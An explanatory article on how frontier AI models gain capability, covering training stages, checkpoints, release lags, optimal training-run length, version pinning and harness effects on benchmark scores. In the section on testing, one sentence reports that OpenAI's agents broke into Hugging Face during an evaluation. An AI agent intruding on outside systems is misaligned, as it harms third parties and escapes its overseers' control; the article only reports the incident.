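# Continuous improvement or release cycles: how frontier AI systems get more capable, and how fast

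## What can be continuous and what can come in steps

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They are large neural networks that write text and code, answer questions and, given the right software, carry out tasks on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train each model in a finite run, then sell it as a numbered version. The model a customer uses normally stays the same until the next version arrives. Yet when researchers plot the measured ability of successive models against their release dates, the points often fall near a smooth curve. Whether AI improves continuously or in steps therefore depends on which quantity one means, and these quantities are easy to confuse.

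### How a model gets its weights, and when they stop changing

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The largest networks have a trillion weights or more. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network produces useful outputs. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, usefully defines learning as what happens when a model's weights change.

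Training comes in stages. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of data. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it generally doesn't yet suit any particular practical use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions in its training text often came in lists. In post-training, developers make the base model more useful by training it further with worked examples, human preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens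 whatever led to success. Developers can build several releases from the same base model.

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Outsiders rarely see any but the last. One exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published 380 checkpoints, 68 of them for the largest model. Each stage of training began from the checkpoint the previous stage produced. A commercial release happens when a company picks one checkpoint from such a series, names it and lets customers use it.

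From then on the weights don't change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a developer documentation page, Anthropic promises that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that any update ships under a new ID. But the systems around the model (the component that routes requests, the safety filters, the procedure that picks each word from the model's predictions) can still change, and this occasionally shifts the model's behaviour slightly. A user who thinks a model "feels different this week" may therefore be right, even though its weights are the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and adds that companies disclose little about how often they update what they serve.

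The model takes the whole conversation as input each time it produces an answer, so if a user mentions that her sister is called Ines, later answers can use the name. In a new conversation, the model no longer has it. Some products appear to get round this. Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details of its users, and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Such features store text and add it to the model's input later. The publication Transformer compares them to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that anyone can delete a stored note, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a single learned pattern from a model's weights.

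Praise and correction don't directly change the weights either, though a company may collect conversations and train a later version on them. Transformer gives two reasons why developers would not want a model to update on every reaction. Malicious users could steer it, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably erase some of its earlier abilities. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. It is the main obstacle to continual learning, which means updating a model from new experience over time while it keeps what it already knew.

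One exception is Cursor, which makes a code editor and retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into a reward signal, adjusts the weights, runs tests to catch anything that got worse, and deploys the new checkpoint. Even so, each checkpoint stays fixed until the next one replaces it. In an earlier post about its autocomplete model, Cursor called its approach unusual and wrote that most other providers bring out new models only as named releases every few months.

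### Four quantities that "progress" runs together

The weights of a deployed model might or might not change over time, and the same is true of the internal frontier, which is the capability of the best model inside a laboratory at a given date. The public frontier is the capability of the best model that outsiders can use at that date. Both frontiers depend on three inputs: computation, algorithms and data. Researchers often combine computation and algorithms into a single figure called effective compute, which is the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

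An invented example shows how differently these can behave. Suppose there is only one laboratory. In January it releases model A, which scores 100 on some test of ability. It finishes model B in May, spends two months on safety checks and releases B in July. It finishes model C in November and releases it the following January. The laboratory's effective compute grows by 10% a month throughout.

| Month | Weights of model A | Internal frontier | Public frontier | Effective compute |
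|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | as released | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| March | unchanged | 103 (unfinished B) | 100 | 121 |
| May | unchanged | 106 (B finished) | 100 | 146 |
| July | unchanged | 108 (unfinished C) | 106 (B released) | 177 |
| September | unchanged | 111 (unfinished C) | 106 | 214 |
| November | unchanged | 114 (C finished) | 106 | 259 |
| January | unchanged | 116 (unfinished D) | 114 (C released) | 314 |

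People could describe the year accurately and still disagree about whether progress was continuous, because they observed different things. A customer whose product stayed on model A saw no change all year. A customer who always switched to the newest model saw no change for six months, then a six-point gain, then no change until an eight-point gain. The laboratory's own staff, who could try unfinished checkpoints, saw gains of two or three points every couple of months. Whoever paid for the computers saw smooth exponential growth.

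The example has two intervals that people mix up. The release interval, from one release to the next, is six months. The release lag, from a model's completion to its release, is two months. During the lag, the laboratory has a finished model that outperforms every model on sale.

Real cases are harder to tabulate, partly because outsiders mostly can't fill in the internal column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about systems that companies use only internally. Progress also depends on several inputs, each with its own curve. The report says that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in initial training. Extra computation at the time of use can improve a customer's answers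 without changing the model's weights, and so can a better harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The customer who stayed with model A might therefore have had a better year than the table suggests.

### The measures

Three measures recur in what follows.

Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text outside its training data. Over $N$ tokens, it is $L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. Some publications instead report perplexity, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

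The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score that gives more credit for success on harder benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between scores are meaningful.

The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced it. The time horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

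Loss applies most naturally to a base model, before post-training has shaped it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, a weekly survey of AI news, reported that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress and help set its pace. The ECI and the time horizon both measure what a model can do, but they differ in what counts as a big step. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the ECI came out. On that conversion, going from one hour to two is the same advance as going from eight hours to sixteen, although the second gain is eight times as large in hours. Steady growth in the ECI is therefore exponential growth in the time horizon, and a claim that ability "jumped" is incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

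### Three senses of "continuous"

People who say that AI progress is continuous, or soon will be, may mean that a model's weights keep changing, that releases come often, or that capability grows without large jumps. Any one of these can easily be true without the others.

A model's weights can keep changing without frequent releases or smooth growth in the capabilities available to the public. In an ordinary training run, the weights change constantly for months while nobody outside the laboratory gets anything, and then customers receive the whole gain in a day. Changes to the weights also don't always improve the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a programming assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, it would be a different model from the one that evaluators tested. It may have become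 more useful to its users, and it may also have lost some of its earlier training.

Frequent releases are compatible with fixed weights and with large jumps in capability. A company could ship a new checkpoint every week, each one frozen until the next, and spend fifty weeks on tone and formatting before releasing a much more capable base model in the fifty-first. Cursor releases often, in what look like small steps. In a comparison on live users, Jackson and colleagues found that 2.28% more of Composer's edits survived in the users' code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A release may also not advance the public frontier at all. In November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were both new, Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Astra matched Fable on the ECI and trailed it on another composite index, so the two releases raised the top ECI score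 at most once.

Capability can grow without large jumps even if a company releases only one model a year and never updates its weights, provided the growth is slow enough. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months and models that advance the frontier appear $\Delta$ months apart, each of them multiplies the horizon by $2^{\Delta/d}$ on average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put $d$ at about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. At that rate, a yearly release would multiply the horizon by about 3.3 and a monthly one by about 1.1, and both schedules would produce the same total growth over a year. A company's move from yearly to monthly releases therefore makes each step smaller, but isn't by itself evidence that its progress has sped up.

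This measure is too imprecise to show steps as small as 10%. METR (2026) estimates that the error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the strongest models at the time. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but METR still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Progress can therefore be fairly uneven even when the points lie near a smooth curve, and an apparent jump may be noise.

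The remaining question is which process sets the pace of improvement, and what would change it. If growing inputs drive improvement and releases only divide it into steps, more frequent releases would change little besides how progress looks from outside. If the length of training runs or pre-release tests limits the pace, shortening them would speed up improvement. And if models began to learn from their own work after deployment, that experience would become another input, one that grows with the number of users.

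## From training run to release: the stages, their length and their overlap

Frontier companies publish little about how long each step of making a model takes. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes almost everything, so its Olmo 3 models are the best source on how the time is divided between steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B, a model with 32 billion weights. The team had 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, while OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Because the project was small by frontier standards, the Olmo figures are a better guide to the order and relative length of the stages than to how long a frontier model takes.

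### From data to finished weights

A good deal of work comes before the 56 days. A laboratory needs data and a recipe. The recipe consists of the design of the network, the mixture of data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Ettinger and colleagues collected a pool of 9 trillion tokens and drew from it a mixture of about 6 trillion. They tested their choices on small models because trying every idea at full size would be too expensive. Small models answer many test questions no better than chance, so a good dataset and a bad one can get the same score. The team therefore measured how much probability the small models gave to correct answers, because that probability rises before the answers improve. They settled the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then quickly applied it to the large one.

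Pretraining took most of the time. The main run covered 5.5 trillion tokens in about 44 days, first on 512 GPUs and then on 1,024. At the team's quoted speed per GPU, the same machines could have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens in that time, so crashes and slowdowns reduced the number processed by roughly a fifth.

Bigger runs bring other problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest current model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeated loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the model's prediction error, during training. The simple remedy, restarting from an earlier checkpoint, didn't stop them from returning. DeepSeek traced them to the part of the network that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. Its fix detects a spike, goes back a short way in training, and temporarily uses slightly older weights to choose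 the sub-networks. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why this works.

A spike sets a run back only to the last good checkpoint, but a serious bug can set it back much further. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) notes that errors sometimes force developers to throw away half-finished runs. It also cites Meta's logbook for its language model OPT, which records so many failures on a cluster of 128 machines that training could not continue for more than a day or two at a stretch.

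After the main run, developers continue training on a smaller amount of selected data, a step they call mid-training. For Olmo 3, this meant 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering. The team ran this step twice in parallel, merged the two sets of weights, and finished in a day and a half. They then trained the model on long documents for another day so that it could take in more text at once.

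Laboratories draw the line between these stages in different places. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models. Mid-training made up 2.5% of the tokens used before post-training for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, and 29% for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. For both models, post-training added less than 1% to the total.

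Post-training takes longer than its token counts suggest. For Olmo 3 Think 32B it took nine of the 56 days, partly because Ettinger and colleagues had to run each step several times to find good settings. They say the theory is less developed for post-training. They trained on worked examples at four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent half a day evaluating and merging the results. Training on preferences between answers should have taken 18 hours but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took five days, and the team lost at least one of them to technical faults.

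At this stage, DeepSeek instead trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to match the predictions of all the specialists, a form of distillation (training one model to imitate another). One advantage is that DeepSeek can train the specialists at the same time.

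Post-training has also become a bigger part of training. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, Epoch AI explains that most language models used to get about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make productive use of much more reinforcement learning, so that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining computation. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI could not have done this immediately on a model as large as GPT-4.5, because it would have run short of time and of computing power for experiments. A laboratory can therefore have a new technique before it is able to use it on its largest model.

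### Testing and staged release

Testing overlaps with the final stages of training, and its results can change the schedule. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that after internal evaluations of Astra it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its safety rules. The company said it would expand testing and security and slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The release began four weeks later, on 3 September.

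OpenAI had already paused some frontier training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data, during an evaluation in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the pause lasted two weeks and included some training for Astra. During the pause, the company tightened network controls and monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. On another page about its safeguards, OpenAI writes that meeting the new security standards has delayed its frontier research. None of these fixes required a new base model, which helps explain why the delays lasted only weeks. A fault in the pretraining data would have taken much longer to fix.

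Releases also often happen in steps. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in its own products but, to do more safety work, held back the API that lets other companies' software use the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Google previewed Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity defenders in late October 2026 and released it to everyone on 10 November, according to the technical website TecAdmin (2026). A model can therefore have several release dates, and anyone measuring the time between releases has to choose which one to use.

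### How long a training run is worth running

Frontier training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4x a year (90% confidence interval 1.3x to 1.5x) across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs can't keep getting longer for much longer, because runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

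The reason is that a run tends to be stuck with what was available when it began. Suppose a laboratory wants the best model it can have by a fixed date $D$. If it starts the run at time $s$, it gets the chips and training methods of that moment. Better ones keep arriving, so the effective compute per month available to a new run grows as $e^{gs}$. A run that starts at $s$ and ends at $D$ has length $T = D - s$ and collects

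$$E = (D-s)\,e^{gs} = e^{gD}\cdot T e^{-gT}.$$

The laboratory's choice of $T$ doesn't affect $e^{gD}$, so only $Te^{-gT}$ matters. Its derivative is $e^{-gT}(1-gT)$, which is positive while $T$ is below $1/g$ and negative above it. The best length is therefore $T = 1/g$. A laboratory that starts earlier to train for longer than this loses more from older chips and methods than it gains from the extra months.

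If effective compute for new runs grows by 3.8x a year, $g = \ln 3.8 \approx 1.34$ and the best length for a run is 0.75 years, or nine months. At 10x a year, $g \approx 2.30$ and the best length is 5.2 months. Epoch AI's estimate multiplies 3x a year from better algorithms by 1.35x from cheaper hardware, which gives about 4x a year and a limit of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times continue on Epoch's trend, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training computation will grow more slowly unless developers compensate by using more chips.

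The table shows how much effective compute a laboratory loses by training for longer or shorter than the best length. It compares runs that all end on the same date, and gives each run's effective compute as a share of the most that any length could achieve.

| Length of run | Growth of 3.8x a year | Growth of 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 65% | 88% |
| 6 months | 93% | 99% |
| 9 months | 100% | 83% |
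| 12 months | 95% | 63% |
| 18 months | 73% | 30% |

At 3.8x a year, a six-month run falls only 7% short of the maximum. A laboratory with another reason to keep its runs short, such as doubt about whether they will work, will readily accept that loss. The formula is best read as an upper limit on run length, and real runs are unsurprisingly shorter.

When progress speeds up, the upper limit on run length falls in proportion, so if $g$ doubles, the best length halves. Since $gT = 1$ at the best length, the effective compute available to new runs grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, during an optimal run, however fast progress is. Faster progress would therefore shorten runs without making the step from one to the next any bigger. But the rest of the cycle may not shrink along with training. Suppose that tests before release always take two months. At 3.8x a year, the run and the tests together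 take eleven months, and at 10x a year just over seven. Progress is 1.7 times as fast in the second case, but the cycle is shorter by a factor of only 1.5, and tests take up 28% of it instead of 18%.

The model's central assumption, that a run can't take advantage of improvements that arrive after it starts, is only partly true. Sevilla and colleagues also considered a laboratory that can add new chips partway through. Growing budgets are then no longer a reason to wait, since the extra money can buy chips for a run already under way. With the slower growth rates they used in 2022, and with hardware improvement as the only reason to wait, the limit on run length was 3.6 years. When the chips could change but the training method was fixed from the start, the limit was 10.2 months. The result therefore depends heavily on whether better methods can be introduced during a run. A commenter on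 the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that laboratories already save checkpoints and can resume from them with an improved method. To the extent that this works, longer runs make sense.

It is also unclear whether developers plan training this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a paper from a 2023 mentorship programme linking Epoch AI with Harvard students, checked the model against 95 past training runs. The longest had lasted six months, which is consistent with most of Epoch's upper bounds, but the data gave less support to the reasoning behind them. The average run used a type of GPU that was two and a half years old. Shorter runs did not have noticeably better hardware, though they should have if developers were trading run length against hardware quality. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, added that hardware and software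 progress is too hard to predict for researchers to plan around it.

Someone from Epoch AI later replied in a comment that the upper bound of about a year still seemed right, but that in practice developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a similar choice at OpenAI, which could have waited another year for a much larger GPT-5, but the market gave it little reason to. This seems a better account of how companies choose. If it is right, competition probably keeps runs shorter than the limit most of the time, and the limit matters mainly because it means the trend towards longer runs has to end.

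### How cycles overlap, and what passes from one to the next

A laboratory that takes nine months to make a model can still release one every three months if it starts a new one every three months. It can pretrain one model while it post-trains another and tests a third. Outsiders rarely see this overlap, but the delays around Astra revealed some of it. *Path to Astra* mentions large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra", which OpenAI had held back on safety grounds. OpenAI restarted the biggest on 28 August 2026, six days before it began to release GPT-6 Astra. That run may have led to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November, but this is a guess from the dates. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of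 the cost.

Successive models can also share work, most valuably a base model. Ettinger and colleagues turned one set of Olmo 3 base models into a Think series that reasons at length before answering, an Instruct series that answers directly, and a series for research on reinforcement learning. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. That took about 12% as much GPU time as the main pretraining run. A laboratory that already has a good base model can therefore produce a better release with a fraction of the compute used to train the base. It is unclear how long it can keep doing so before the gains run out, and Olmo 3.1 is only one example.

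Distillation passes abilities between models that don't share weights. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family on answers written by R1, DeepSeek's own much larger reasoning model. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the distilled model scored 70.3 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while Alibaba's own post-trained model of that size scored 15.7. Both models started from the same pretraining, so most of what a user would see as a new generation of model came from the training that followed.

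For the closed models, claims about which releases share a base model are mostly inference. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.5 had OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. If so, everything from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 reused or revised older pretraining. Some outside analysts instead think that GPT-5.2 already had a new base and that GPT-5.4 was the same base with much more reinforcement learning. They suspect that OpenAI deliberately releases each new base with just enough reinforcement learning to beat the previous model, then improves it over several releases until the next base is ready. Customers would then see many small improvements from a few large steps in pretraining. This strategy is plausible, but both accounts of OpenAI's releases are unconfirmed.

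Knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which a model's training data end, offer another clue to timing. TecAdmin lists a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1 June for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both came out on 17 November, between five and six months after their cutoffs. The gap was about as long for Claude Fable 5.2, which has a June cutoff and came out on 9 November. Developers can add newer documents after the main pretraining run, so the dates can't show whether Astra and Sol share a base, and a recent cutoff doesn't prove that a model has a new base.

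Sometimes a new model can't reuse its predecessor's weights. The model in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) replaced the standard design of Olmo 3 with a mixed one, which required a new pretraining run. The new 7-billion-weight model needed 49% fewer tokens than its predecessor to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its makers still kept nearly all of Olmo 3's training settings, followed most of its mid-training procedure, and tried its post-training recipe on the new model. Much of the experience a laboratory gains from one model is in its data, code and staff, which it can still use after a change of design.

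A laboratory can also update an existing base model by continuing its pretraining on newer data. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that mixes in some of the old data to limit how much the model forgets. The paper also describes forgetting as a risk in the post-training behind successive versions. Reusing a base model saves months, but at some point it may be safer to train a new one.

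### What a version name covers

Companies choose their own version names, so the names are a poor guide to which stages a company repeated. Olmo 3.1 Think is Olmo 3 Think with three more weeks of reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 may have had an entirely new base model, although its name suggests a similarly small update. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to verified organisations.

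One name can also cover several checkpoints. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed some of Astra's published test results shortly after its launch. A spokesperson said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, the harness and the test run, and that the corrections were meant to reflect the model people could use. Some of the original figures may have come from a checkpoint that was never on sale. Given this variation, a two-point difference between neighbouring releases doesn't mean much.

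Changes to a model that kept the same name were a bigger problem for users in 2023. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which many people knew only by that name, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In their revised results, its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the evidence showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The original test had used only prime numbers, so a model's accuracy would appear to collapse if it switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime". Much of the code had failed only because the June version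 put formatting marks around it. Such changes could still break software that depended on the March behaviour.

Developers can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its ID. In 2023, OpenAI offered dated names for the March and June versions of GPT-4, alongside the general name "gpt-4", which OpenAI switched from the first to the second. Anthropic used to put the date in the ID, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Its newer IDs, such as claude-fable-5-2, have no date, but under the policy described earlier they also refer to fixed snapshots.

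Providers eventually retire pinned versions. According to TecAdmin's list of retirements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ends on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after the date in its ID, and OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. A program that requests a retired model normally gets an error, and its owner has to choose a replacement. From 1 December, Google instead redirects requests for two of its older models, sending gemini-2.5-pro requests to gemini-3.8-flash and gemini-2.5-flash requests to gemini-3.5-flash-lite. Software that uses the old names keeps working, but its answers come from a different model.

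## How a system improves while its weights stay fixed

A model with fixed weights still responds to what its harness gives it, so developers can improve a system without a training run by changing the text the model receives, connecting it to other software, or running it for longer. In July 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games, from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The settings controlled how much of its own earlier work the model could see.

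### What developers can change

The quickest thing to change is the prompt, the text a developer puts in front of a user's request, because a developer can write a new one and ship it the same day. The prompt may contain instructions, a few solved examples, or a request to reason step by step, which leads the model to write out intermediate results and build on them. A prompt stops helping once the model already does what it asks. For example, reasoning models learn to work step by step during post-training, so asking them to do it adds little.

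Tools let a model hand over part of the work. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness runs the search, calculation or program and adds the result to the model's input. Connecting a new tool takes from an hour to several weeks of ordinary programming. But a model can have every tool it needs and still do the job badly. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 85 engineering jobs, such as sizing cables or routing pipes, with tools for reading documents, editing spreadsheets and running code. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, scored 50.6%. On the design tasks, its work met 91% of the requirements on average, but only 41% of the items it delivered met every requirement for safety and feasibility.

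Retrieved documents and memory files give the model facts that its weights lack. In retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the input. Memory files hold notes from earlier sessions, such as Claude Code's notes on its users' preferences. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also describes "skills", folders of instructions that an agent opens when a task calls for them. Anyone can add a note in seconds, but the model will still lack a fact it later needs if nobody wrote it down or the search misses it.

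All this text has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some windows now hold more than a million tokens. A longer window takes more time to release than a new prompt because it usually requires some training. Olmo 3's training, for example, included an extra day on long documents. Models can also struggle to find the right detail in long text, and OpenAI says that a fuller window can slightly impair performance. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary.

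More computation per answer usually means letting the model reason for longer before it replies, which providers often offer as a setting. Longer reasoning can make up for a weaker model, within limits. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on AI governance, that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also note that longer reasoning did little for earlier models, until reinforcement learning taught models to benefit from it. Providers can therefore ship the setting quickly, but the training that makes it useful takes longer.

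A developer can also run many copies of a model on one problem. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time and attempts are independent. Twenty attempts then include at least one success with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. This is useful for programming, where automatic tests can identify the attempt that works. Without such a check, the harness can take the most common answer, but that lowers accuracy if the copies tend to make the same mistake.

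Copies can also divide up the work. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a system from the researchers' own company, Spine AI, in which one copy plans, others carry out the plan and another reviews the result. On 53 medical conversation tasks, the version built around Claude Fable 5 scored an average of 19.9 points higher than the model answering directly. Five tasks accounted for 12.8 of those points, and the median change was a slight drop. The cost per task rose from $0.29 to $2.13.

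### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which OpenAI changed its settings, puts an agent into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent earns credit for each level it clears, depending on how many actions it needed compared with people, and later levels count for more. In September 2026, the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

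The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface. With each request, it sends back earlier game states and the model's visible replies, where the model can keep notes, but it discards the model's private reasoning. When the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the provider built for its model. For Astra, it carries private reasoning over from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

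| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

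The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as large at the same effort. Reasoning effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Adapter, partly because scores near 100% leave no room for improvement. The difference also fits what OpenAI saw with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out each game again before every move because it couldn't see its earlier reasoning. A model in that position uses much of its effort rediscovering what it had already found.

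The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from the same model, tested for the same launch, so the difference between them is not a gain over time. The most widely shared comparison made this mistake by setting Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the site's earlier coverage and gave the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. By that comparison, the new model accounts for 55 points of the apparent 92-point rise and the harness for 37. This split depends on which change is counted first, because Sol also scores higher when its harness keeps more context.

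ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Adapter is closer to what a customer can get by using the provider's own features, so neither figure is Astra's "real" score. The gap shows that Astra's weights were already good enough for a nearly perfect score, and that the Standard harness left out information Astra needed to reach it.

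The harnesses differ in how they handle old turns, whether they invite the model to keep notes, and whether they carry over its private reasoning. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to measure the effect of each difference by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The Standard harness averaged 9.2 points. When it summarised old turns instead of dropping them, the average rose to 63.1. With summaries but without the one sentence that invites the model to keep notes, the average was 36.3. The Provider Adapter, which lacks that sentence but carries over private reasoning, averaged 71.8. A harness can therefore close most of the gap without carrying over private reasoning. Each difference's exact share of the gap is uncertain, because each average rests on one run per game, and two runs of the same game in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius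 also picked games with a large gap between the harnesses.

A second experiment by Lencevicius was much better controlled. A cheap model, gpt-6-luna, was given a fact early in an episode and needed it later, after the harness had dropped that part of the conversation. It succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it couldn't, about what guessing would give. This probably helps explain why the harness matters so much on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules. A programming agent that loses part of its history, by contrast, can usually open the file again.

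### What the gains are worth

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such improvements on a common scale. If an improved model trained with computation $C$ performs as well as an unimproved model trained with $C'$, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. They found that most of the techniques they surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5, and some more than 20.

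| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
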